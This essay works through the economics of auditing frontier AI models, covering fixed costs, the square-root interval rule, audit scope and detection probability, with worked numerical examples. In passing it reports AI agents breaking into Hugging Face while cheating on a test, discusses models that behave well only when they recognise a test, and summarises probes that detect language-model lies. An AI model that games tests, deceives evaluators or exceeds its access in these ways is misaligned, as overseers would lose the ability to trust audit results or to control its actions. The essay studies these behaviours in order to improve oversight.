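# How often and how extensively to audit frontier AI models when each audit has a fixed cost

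## What is an audit of an AI model, and which of its costs are fixed?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make claims about their safety and security, for instance that a model cannot give real help to someone making a biological weapon or that thieves could not easily copy it. An audit is a check of such claims by an independent outside party, using information that is not public. Academics and customers also test AI products, but they see only what any user sees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reason for letting outsiders see more. The company cannot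 publish some relevant facts because they are commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, but an outsider can study them and publish a reasoned conclusion.

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example through a set of hacking exercises, and supplies one kind of evidence for an audit. The auditor may also read internal documents, inspect safeguards and question staff. The field uses these terms loosely. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) count evaluations, inspections and monitoring all as auditing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, uses the word "assessment" instead and does not cover broader auditing. By the stricter standard of Brundage and colleagues, full frontier auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they count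 METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as an early case at their lowest level of assurance. For that review, the evaluator METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's own risk report.

An audit is meant to find faults, which are dangerous capabilities, failed safeguards or broken practices. A developer makes a submission each time it hands over a model, or a changed version of one, for audit. A model or change must pass a release audit before the developer may deploy it. Periodic audits take place at intervals and cover models and practices already in use.

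Existing checks resemble both release audits and periodic audits. The US and UK government institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and METR published a summary of its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Developers have mostly taken part voluntarily, so these checks happen when a release audit would but cannot hold a model back. METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to periodic audits.

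### Who does the auditing

Non-profit evaluators do much of the auditing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for testing how far models can carry out long tasks and AI research on their own, and SecureBio examines biological risks. Commercial firms have begun to audit models too. Anthropic, for example, has hired Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Governments run their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire.

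Brundage and colleagues put the pool of AI auditors at perhaps a few hundred full-time staff across the specialised non-profits and government institutes, with more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute alone. Auditors' time is therefore scarce even where money is not, and the weeks they spend on contracts and computer accounts leave less time for testing.

### One audit, step by step

An audit begins with a contract that sets out which risks, systems and practices the auditor will examine, and how deeply. The contract also covers what the auditor may see, how it must protect the material and what it may publish. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate these terms confidentially and separately for each engagement. The negotiations can be hard. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety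 push*, from October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic then announced, it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The parties have to agree on these terms whether the auditor will run ten tests or a thousand, so the cost of this step is almost entirely fixed.

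The auditor next needs secure access. The developer may issue monitored laptops, set aside a room on its premises or build an isolated computing environment where the auditor can run tests without taking secrets out and without the developer watching. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Vetting people and setting up accounts costs about the same for a short audit as for a long one, but the cost jumps when the auditor needs deeper access, for instance to a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

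The cost of preparing tests is partly fixed. Before any result counts, the auditor has to learn how the developer serves the model and get its own test software to run on it. Brundage and colleagues list the problems that arise at this stage: interface bugs that appear only after hours of running, tight limits on the number of queries, new reasoning settings that break old assumptions, and model updates in the middle of the test period. An auditor can lose days to these problems whether it has one question to answer or fifty. The cost of writing the tests, however, rises with the number of risks covered, because each risk needs its own tests and often its own specialist, such as a biologist or a security expert.

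Testing is the part of an audit whose cost most clearly depends on scope. The joint exercise by US AISI and UK AISI covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the effectiveness of safeguards. A fifth subject would have needed more testers and more computing time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, two kinds of testing are especially demanding. Repeating the developer's own evaluations in full takes a lot of time and computing, and attacking the safeguards by hand takes a lot of skilled labour. Assessors therefore tend to reproduce only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

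The number of staff interviews also grows with an audit's scope. A narrow audit may need one or two interviews about who is responsible for what, while a broad audit needs interviews with people from the safety, security, policy and product teams to check whether staff follow the written procedures.

Reporting the results has both fixed and variable costs. More findings take longer to write up. But every report, whatever its length, also goes through a round in which the developer corrects factual errors and asks for redactions, and the auditor decides what to accept. The auditor must also state what it examined, what it left out, and how much confidence the reader should place in the result (the level of assurance).

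The amount of follow-up work depends less on an audit's scope than on what it finds. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. If METR had found the support adequate, little follow-up would have been needed. Instead, it produced an updated review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make, and committed to publishing another if the revised report differed in ways that affected its opinion (METR, 2026).

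Put together, the steps give a rough rule for what one audit costs:

cost = K + c × units of testing

K is the fixed cost, which does not depend on the audit's scope. It includes most of the contract and access costs, the technical set-up, and the review round for the report. Each unit of testing adds a variable cost c, where a unit might be a day of a tester's work and the computing it uses. Treating total cost as a straight line is a simplification, because specialists and deeper access add cost in jumps. Also, when evaluators stay inside a company, much of K becomes a standing cost that is the same however many checks they make.

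### Who bears the cost

The auditor's fee is the most visible part of the cost. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that even a limited engagement costs several hundred thousand dollars. The developer does not always pay this fee. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, while the non-profits with which it is discussing pilots would use their own money. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. When a charity or a government pays, K is no smaller, but it comes out of a different budget, so the developer has less reason to economise on it.

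Every audit takes up the developer's staff time. Lawyers negotiate, engineers set up access and fix what breaks, safety staff assemble documents and give interviews, and someone senior reads the draft report. These are often the people who would otherwise be working on the safeguards being audited.

Audits cause delay mainly when they take place before a model's release. While a finished model waits, the developer loses revenue and falls behind competitors, and customers go without the product. A periodic audit of a model already in use delays nothing unless it finds a fault. The pressure to keep delays short is reflected in how little time evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues found that they rarely have more than a few weeks and often have only days. If the fixed work of arranging contracts and access takes up some of that time, less is left for testing, however large the budget.

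Audits also create a security risk, because each outside person or machine with access gives thieves another way to reach a model or the details of its safeguards. Evaluators are already targets. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole an access key and a later one involving systematic probing. The key gave access only to models that anyone could already use, so the first incident is stronger evidence that attackers are interested in evaluators than that audits cause harm. If a dangerous model did leak through an evaluator, the public would bear much of the loss. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study of outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies, also lists damage to the developer's reputation as a cost, and suggests that practices from other industries can partly reduce these problems.

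Different parties bear these costs, so they can disagree about K in good faith. A government that counts only fees will think frequent audits cost little, while a developer that counts its own delay, but not the harm a missed fault would do to others, will think they cost too much.

### One large audit or several small ones

Suppose an auditor has $1.2 million a year to spend on one developer, K is $200,000, and each unit of testing costs $1,000. These numbers are invented for illustration. The auditor spaces its audits evenly and spends the same amount on each.

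| Audits per year | Units of testing in each | Units of testing in the year | Time between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 months |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 6 months |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 4 months |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 3 months |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 months |

Each extra audit incurs the fixed cost K again. With four audits a year, each gets a tenth of the testing that the single large audit would get. If there were no fixed cost, each would get a quarter. With six a year, contracts, accounts and paperwork use up the whole budget, leaving no money for testing.

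The last column is the audit interval, which limits how long a fault can exist before an auditor can find it. A safeguard that breaks the day after an audit can stay broken for almost twelve months before the next one if audits are yearly, or almost three if they are quarterly. The interval matters more for AI than for most audited products because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

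Auditing more often helps only if the audits detect the fault. An audit's detection probability, d, is the chance that it finds a fault that is present, and it depends on the audit's scope. A hundred units of testing may be enough to show that a filter has been switched off, but far too few to reveal a dangerous capability that appears only with skilled prompting. Four quarterly audits of that size could all miss the capability, while one audit of a thousand units might find it.

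Some faults lie outside an audit's scope, and for those d is zero at any frequency. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour arose much earlier in development than the final version of a model, which is what outside evaluators had usually received, shortly before release. More frequent tests of final versions would still have missed it. To find it, an auditor would have had to examine models still in development and how the company was using them internally, and this wider scope would have made each audit cost more.

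## If every audit costs the same, how long should the interval between audits be?

We assume the developer is honest, meaning that it neither prepares specially for audits nor picks convenient dates for them. Every audit has the same scope and therefore the same total price, K, which includes testing. We also assume that each audit finds every fault present (real audits miss some) and that the developer immediately repairs whatever the auditor finds. The only decision left is how long to wait between audits.

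If audits take place every T years and each costs K, they cost K/T a year, so a longer interval lowers the annual cost.

Longer intervals also let faults last. Suppose that new faults arise at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that each does damage worth h a year until someone finds it. A new fault is equally likely to arise on any day between two audits, so on average it lasts half the interval, and faults cost λ × h × T/2 a year. The two costs together are:

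yearly cost = K/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + λh/2, is zero, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2K/λh)

At that interval, audits and faults cost the same amount, and the total is √(2Kλh). Only the product of λ and h matters, so a developer with many minor faults may need the same interval as one with a few serious faults. Slow repairs do not change the best T, because if every repair takes a month, every fault lasts a month longer whatever the interval.

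### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an audit costs $2 million, a fault arises once every two years on average (λ = 0.5 per year), and an undetected fault costs $32 million a year. The best interval is then √((2 × 2)/(0.5 × 32)) = √(4/16) = 0.5 years, or six months.

| Audit interval | Audits, $ million a year | Undetected faults, $ million a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 16 | 17 |
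| 1 year | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 months | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 months | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 month | 24 | 0.7 | 24.7 |

If K quadrupled to $8 million, the best interval would double to a year and the total would double to $16 million. A higher fixed cost is therefore a reason to audit less often, but the best interval grows only with the square root of that cost. If better contracts and standing access arrangements cut K to $500,000, the best interval would fall to three months and the total to $4 million. Cheaper audits would reduce harm as well as fees, since faults would cost $2 million a year instead of $4 million.

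### Where the rule comes from

The formula comes from manufacturing. In *How Many Parts to Make at Once*, Harris (1913) asked how large a batch a manufacturer should produce. Each batch has a set-up cost, which favours large batches, but large batches leave parts in storage and tie up capital. The formula for the best batch size has the same square-root form. Set-up cost corresponds to K, and parts in storage correspond to faults that no audit has found yet.

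Harris was an engineer with a high-school education who later became a patent lawyer. *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model* (Erlenkotter, 2013) traces how his paper disappeared from view for 75 years, partly because the magazine that printed it advised readers to tear out articles and file them. It also reports a suggestion that Harris borrowed the idea from Lord Kelvin's 1881 rule for the thickness of electrical cables, which balances the price of metal against the energy that a thin cable wastes.

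Barlow, Hunter and Proschan brought the problem to inspection in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963). Their subject was equipment that can fail without anyone noticing until the next check. Standby generators and stored missiles are the standard examples, and a safeguard that has quietly stopped working is much the same. A textbook chapter, *Inspection Policies*, gives the exact condition for the interval that minimises expected cost up to the moment someone detects a failure. In the notation used here it is:

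e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λK/h

For the worked example, the solution is about 5.8 months. Minimising the cost per year instead, with free repairs, gives about 6.6 months. Both differ slightly from six months because a generator that has failed cannot fail again before the next check. An AI developer can have several faults at once, and if their costs simply add up, the square-root rule is exact.

Evenly spaced dates also suit an honest developer. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that pays a lump sum for each inspection. It finds that scheduled reviews work best when the regulator mainly wants information and has little need to give the firm an incentive to behave well.

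### What a wrong interval costs

Harris's readers could look up set-up costs and interest in the factory's accounts, but no AI developer's accounts show λ or h, so any interval calculated from estimates of them will be somewhat wrong. Moderate errors add little to the total cost. If the chosen interval is r times the best one, the total cost is (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. An interval 20% too long adds less than 2%, one 50% too long adds about 8%, and one twice or half the right length adds 25%. An interval ten times too long or too short raises the total cost to about five times the minimum.

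Errors in λ or h matter even less, because T depends only on the square root of their product. Suppose that in the worked example λh is known only to lie between $4 million and $64 million a year, a sixteenfold range. The best interval is then between three months and a year, and choosing six months costs at most 25% more than the best interval would.

A developer and a regulator who agree on all the numbers could still prefer different intervals, because the interval affects who bears the cost. In the worked example, annual and quarterly audits both lead to a total cost of $10 million. With annual audits, $8 million of that is damage from faults, much of which may fall on the public. With quarterly audits, $8 million is the cost of auditing, which falls on the developer, the auditor and whoever funds them.

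Very frequent audits also take staff time away from safety work, a drawback that the formula leaves out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives this as one reason to limit audit frequency. It treats a yearly cycle as the professional baseline and suggests half-yearly or quarterly cycles for selected high-risk areas. The paper is about a company's own auditors, but the point applies to external audits too. If audits come so often that safety staff fall behind, λ may rise. This is a reason to prefer the longer of two intervals that look equally good by the formula.

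### Counting change or use instead of months

Airlines schedule maintenance partly by flight hours. Varas and colleagues cite the US "A check", a routine inspection every 400 to 600 flight hours. Flight hours are a sensible measure because flying both wears out parts and exposes passengers to the danger of worn parts. When faults and damage each grow in proportion to use, the best interval is a fixed amount of use. If an airline flies a plane twice as much, the plane should be checked twice as often.

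AI models fit this pattern only in part, because they don't wear out with use. New faults come mostly from changes, such as retraining, a new tool, a different filter or a wider group of users. The damage from a fault depends on how many people use the model and for how long. The interval between audits should therefore shrink as changes become more frequent, but by less than it would if audits came after a fixed number of changes.

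Suppose the developer in the worked example makes ten significant updates a year and one in twenty introduces a fault, which gives λ = 0.5 as before. Auditing every six months then means auditing after every five updates. If the developer speeds up to 40 updates a year, each as risky as before, the fault rate rises to two a year. The best interval falls to three months, or ten updates, so the best schedule is more frequent than every six months but less frequent than every five updates. Audits and faults together would cost $16 million a year on that schedule. The total would be $20 million if the developer kept auditing every six months, because faults would last longer, and also $20 million if it kept auditing every five updates, because it would pay for eight audits a year instead of four.

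The best time for an audit also depends on when the model changes. If a developer makes one major change every six months, an audit a week after each change leaves a new fault in place for about a week. An audit a week before each change costs the same but leaves the fault in place for almost six months.

Applying this requires a definition of a significant change. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the model version, safety settings and means of deployment it depends on, along with criteria for which changes call for re-evaluation. They want developers to warn auditors of upcoming changes, and auditors not to overreact to each one. They concede that the field has not agreed on what should trigger a new certificate, including how large a capability gain would have to be. The internal-audit paper lists safety incidents, unexpected capability gains and crossing preset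 test thresholds as possible triggers.

Relying on triggers alone can fail because a jump in capabilities may already be too large for the developer's safeguards by the time anyone notices it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because the policy tied new evaluations to meaningful new capabilities. A regular, frequent schedule does not depend on anyone noticing a jump. Auditors can easily combine the two approaches by auditing after a defined amount of change or a maximum time, whichever comes first. The maximum time covers faults that arise without a visible change, and the square-root rule can set it.

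Different parts of a company also change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each claim at a pace that matches how quickly the facts behind it change. A filter that engineers adjust every week has a higher λ than the company's reporting lines. Since much of K goes to contracts and access that serve every subject, an auditor can save money by checking slow-changing subjects on every second or fourth visit instead of on separate dates.

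### How fast frontier models change

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days (a little over four months) for models since 2023, compared with 165 days using its older set of tasks.

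By spring 2026 those tasks were too easy for the best models. METR released a new version in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

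Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best. That is faster than predicted by the trend since late 2024, which is about 14 points a year, though they caution that it is one data point. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report on the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

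Progress at Anthropic may have sped up further. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week examination of the company's internal data. METR reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version of the report, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

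A simpler measure is how often the leading model changes. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts twenty models that have held the lead since early 2024, or roughly one every month and a half, after a year in which GPT-4 held it alone. If an auditor came once a year, several newer models could easily have replaced the one it last examined.

Suppose λh doubled every four months, about as fast as METR's time horizon. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of λh, so it would halve every eight months. An interval of six months would shrink to three months after eight months, and to about three weeks after two years. The yearly cost would double every eight months, from $8 million to $64 million over the same two years, half of it for audits. The developer would then need 16 audits a year, and the few hundred people who do this work could not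 audit many companies that often.

An auditor in this position should shorten the interval before the first six months have passed. *Inspection Policies* gives the mathematician Keller's method for a failure rate that changes over time. At each moment, the best number of checks a year is √(λh/2K), using the current value of λh. With the same doubling, the first five audits would come about 4.8, 8.2, 10.8, 13.0 and 14.8 months from the start, compared with only two audits by then on a fixed six-month schedule.

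### Why capability is only a rough guide

None of these measures tracks λh directly, and the choice of measure can determine the answer. For the same models, METR's time horizon doubles every few months, while Epoch's index rises by a roughly steady number of points. The best interval would shrink by about 65% a year if λh grew in proportion to the time horizon, but by about 4% a year if it grew in proportion to the index. Neither scale measures damage, so neither can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

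The time horizon is itself an imperfect measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates of the doubling time seem more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

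Results from real work are also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data like these to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in practice, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, an auditor that sets its interval by the benchmarks will audit too often, at least for faults that depend on agents doing long tasks unaided.

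Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out most of what determines λ and h. The fault rate, λ, depends on how often engineers change the system and how carefully they check their work. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, which may have lowered its λ while its models were improving. The harm from a fault, h, depends on who can exploit it and what they could do without it. In a test by Epoch, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Once attackers can download a model with that ability, a failed safeguard on a closed model of similar skill adds less harm. Harm can also jump after a small gain in capability, for example if the gain makes a model just good enough to help build a biological weapon.

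Rapid capability growth is still a reason for a regulator to suspect that λh is rising and to recalculate the interval every few months. But the regulator should not convert a benchmark's doubling time directly into an audit schedule.

### When faults are rare or the harm is permanent

Audits should provide evidence about λ, but slowly. Even if λ is 0.5, there is a 37% chance that no fault arises in two years. An auditor that finds nothing in that time can rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year, at the usual 95% standard. At 1.5 a year, the best interval in the worked example would be three and a half months. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) offers one way to choose a schedule when λ is unknown, a minimax schedule, which keeps the worst possible result as mild as possible.

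The cost of a fault is even harder to estimate. Many of the faults that worry people most do no visible damage for years and then might contribute to a disaster. The formula can handle this if h is the expected cost per year of an undetected fault. If an undetected fault has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $32 billion disaster, its expected cost is $32 million a year, the same h as in the worked example. The formula applies even if the disaster is irreversible, like the theft of a model that nobody can recover, because the risk builds up over time and stops when someone repairs the fault. The chance of such a disaster is about one in 8,000 a year with audits every six months and one in 4,000 with yearly audits.

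Some harm does not build up steadily. If attackers need time to discover a weakness and then exploit it more and more, the damage might grow with the square of the time the weakness lasts. The best interval is then proportional to the cube root of K, so quadrupling K lengthens it by about 59%, whereas the basic rule would double it. Other faults may do all their harm at once. When a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, copies spread on the first day and no periodic audit can get them back, so only a release audit can prevent that harm.

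Expected cost is a poor guide when nobody can put a defensible figure on the loss. Raising the assumed loss from $32 billion to $3.2 trillion cuts the best interval from six months to 18 days, and an interval wrong by that much adds a lot to expected cost. For a loss that ends many lives, or humanity's ability to recover, any dollar figure may be arbitrary. An average over many years also means little if one disaster would leave no later years to average over. And the people who would suffer the loss may not accept that other people's savings on audits can make up for it.

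The alternative to minimising expected cost is to set a limit on risk and choose the longest interval that stays within it. *Inspection Policies* describes both approaches for a hospital or power-plant generator, where the risk is that the generator is dead during a power cut. For AI, the corresponding risk is the chance that an undetected fault is present at a random moment, which is roughly λT/2 when it is small. In the worked example, six-monthly audits leave this chance at about 12%. A limit of 1% would require T to be no more than 0.02/λ, or about two weeks.

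Because K does not appear in that calculation, the fixed cost does not affect how often audits happen under a limit on risk. It affects only the annual bill, which here is about $50 million. Preventing faults also becomes more valuable, because halving λ would double the permitted interval and halve the audit bill. Under the square-root rule, it would lengthen the interval by only 41%.

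## How much should each audit examine?

The square-root rule assumes that every audit finds every fault. In practice the detection probability, d, is below 1 and rises with the audit's scope. The auditor therefore has to choose both the interval, T, and the number of testing units per audit, n.

A fault that arises between two audits waits T/2 on average for the next one. Each time an audit misses it, the fault lasts another full interval. Suppose that misses are independent, so that one miss makes the next no more likely. An auditor then needs 1/d attempts on average to find the fault, which means 1/d − 1 misses before the success. The average time to discovery is:

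T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If d is 1, this is T/2, as before. If d is 0.5, it is 1.5T, so faults last three times as long as they would with perfect audits on the same dates.

An audit with n units of testing costs K + cn. Writing d(n) for the detection probability that n units achieve, the total is:

yearly cost = (K + cn)/T + λhT(1/d(n) − 1/2)

For any given scope, the best interval is √((K + cn)/(λh(1/d(n) − 1/2))), and the lowest yearly cost is:

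2√(λh × (K + cn)(1/d(n) − 1/2))

The best scope is therefore the n that minimises (K + cn)(1/d(n) − 1/2). The risk, λh, drops out because it raises the cost of every scope by the same proportion. When the risk is higher, audits should be more frequent but stay the same size. A higher K makes the best audits larger and less frequent, because an auditor that has paid a high fixed cost should test more in each audit.

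### A worked example

Suppose each unit of testing costs $0.5 million and catches half of the faults that earlier units in the same audit missed, so d = 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Let λh be $16 million a year, as in the earlier example.

| Fixed cost K, $ million | Best scope, units | Detection probability | Best interval | Average time to discovery | Total, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 8 weeks | 2.8 months | 7.6 |
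| 1 | 3 | 87.5% | 6 months | 3.8 months | 10.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 94% | 10½ months | 6.0 months | 15.9 |

When K is $0.1 million, the auditor makes about six visits a year and does one unit of testing on each. When K is $1 million, it does almost the same amount of testing in a year, but in two visits of three units each. If λh quadrupled to $64 million while K stayed at $1 million, the interval between audits would halve to about three months, and each audit would still contain three units.

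Moderate errors in scope add little to the total cost if the auditor adjusts the interval between audits to match. With K at $1 million, using two or four units instead of three raises the total cost by only 2% or 3%, but using one unit raises it by 18%.

If K were zero, the best plan in this example would be to run the smallest possible audit as often as the budget allowed. That is the appeal of continuous auditing, in which automated checks run all the time.

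### When risk does affect scope

The result holds only if the auditor can choose the interval. If a law or contract requires one audit a year, the best scope depends on the risk instead of K, because the developer pays K once a year whatever the scope. With the same detection curve and yearly audits, the best scope is three units when λh is $4 million, five when it is $16 million and seven when it is $64 million. Release audits are similar, since the developer's release dates set the interval.

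The balance between different risks also affects how much each audit should examine, even when their total doesn't. Suppose K is $1 million and λh is $16 million, with $12 million from one kind of fault and $4 million from another, and each kind needs its own tests. The best audit then has three units of testing for the first kind and two for the second. Doubling the risk from both kinds would change the interval between audits but not this split.

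A limit on risk leads to the same choice of scope as minimising expected cost, because the cheapest way to stay within the limit is again to minimise (K + cn)(1/d(n) − 1/2). With perfect audits, K had no effect on the interval under such a limit, but once scope is a choice, a higher K leads to more thorough audits, which can be further apart. With λ at 0.5 and a 1% limit on the chance that an undetected fault is present, the interval would be about 5 days when K is $0.1 million, 11 days when it is $1 million and 13 days when it is $5 million.

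### Faults that repetition cannot find

The model's weakest assumption is that audits miss faults independently. Suppose an audit finds 87.5% of faults. If its misses are independent, only one fault in 4,096 survives four audits. But the audit may always find most kinds of fault and never find the rest, in which case the same 12.5% of faults survive however many times it is repeated. A single round of audits would give the same results in both cases.

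If blind spots like this hid a tenth of the faults in the worked example from the audit, and each fault lasted three years before someone found it by other means, those faults would cost $4.8 million a year. Neither changing the interval between audits nor doing more of the same testing would reduce that cost.

A model that behaves differently when tested creates a blind spot of this kind. If it can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does, the auditor will learn no more from a hundred tests than from one. The auditor needs evidence that the model cannot control so easily, such as records of real use or measurements of the model's internal workings.

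### Trading access against data and computing

Deeper access to a model mostly adds to K, while extra queries and computing mostly add to the variable cost. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how far access, queries and computing can replace one another. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it could learn from, and how large it was. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next added the numerical scores behind the output, and higher levels added the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

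The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for the probes to audit, and gave each probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes of moderate size or larger. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

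In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The probes had to detect these substitutions in 1,500 small classifiers, using up to 1,400 queries to each. The measure here is the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the numerical score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100, and larger probes rarely helped.

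The third task used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled conversations had to decide whether a reply was a lie. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 conversations to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. Probes without hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations, while probes with one layer scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Enough data could make up for the missing layers for Mistral, but not for the other three models. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

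With the most data and full access, these probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, where an instruction told the model to deceive, but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often made the probes slightly worse on the other kinds, probably because it fitted them more closely to the original kind. An auditor who judged such a probe by its score on the kind of lie it was trained on would greatly overestimate d.

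The study is better evidence about the pattern than about the amounts. Two of its tasks used tiny models, and all three used artificial data. Its performance maps show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results. But better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

We can use the scope formula to estimate how much deeper access is worth. In the worked example with K at $1 million, suppose deeper access makes each unit of testing as effective as two were before. The best audit would then have two units instead of three, and the access would be worth having if it added less than about $0.8 million to K. For a fairness check, deeper access would probably add cost with little benefit. Detecting substituted answers requires some access beyond the prediction, whatever it costs, because without it d never rises above chance.

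### How many checks reveal a pattern

An audit of a company's practices usually has to rely on samples. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose sampling to address the worry that AI now writes so much of the code at leading developers that the people responsible no longer understand it. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, study it, and then question the responsible staff in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Staff could not use AI to answer and would have little time to prepare, because the auditor wants to learn what they understood when they approved the work. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they fixed the problem.

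Their calculation gives the number of checks needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 checks | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

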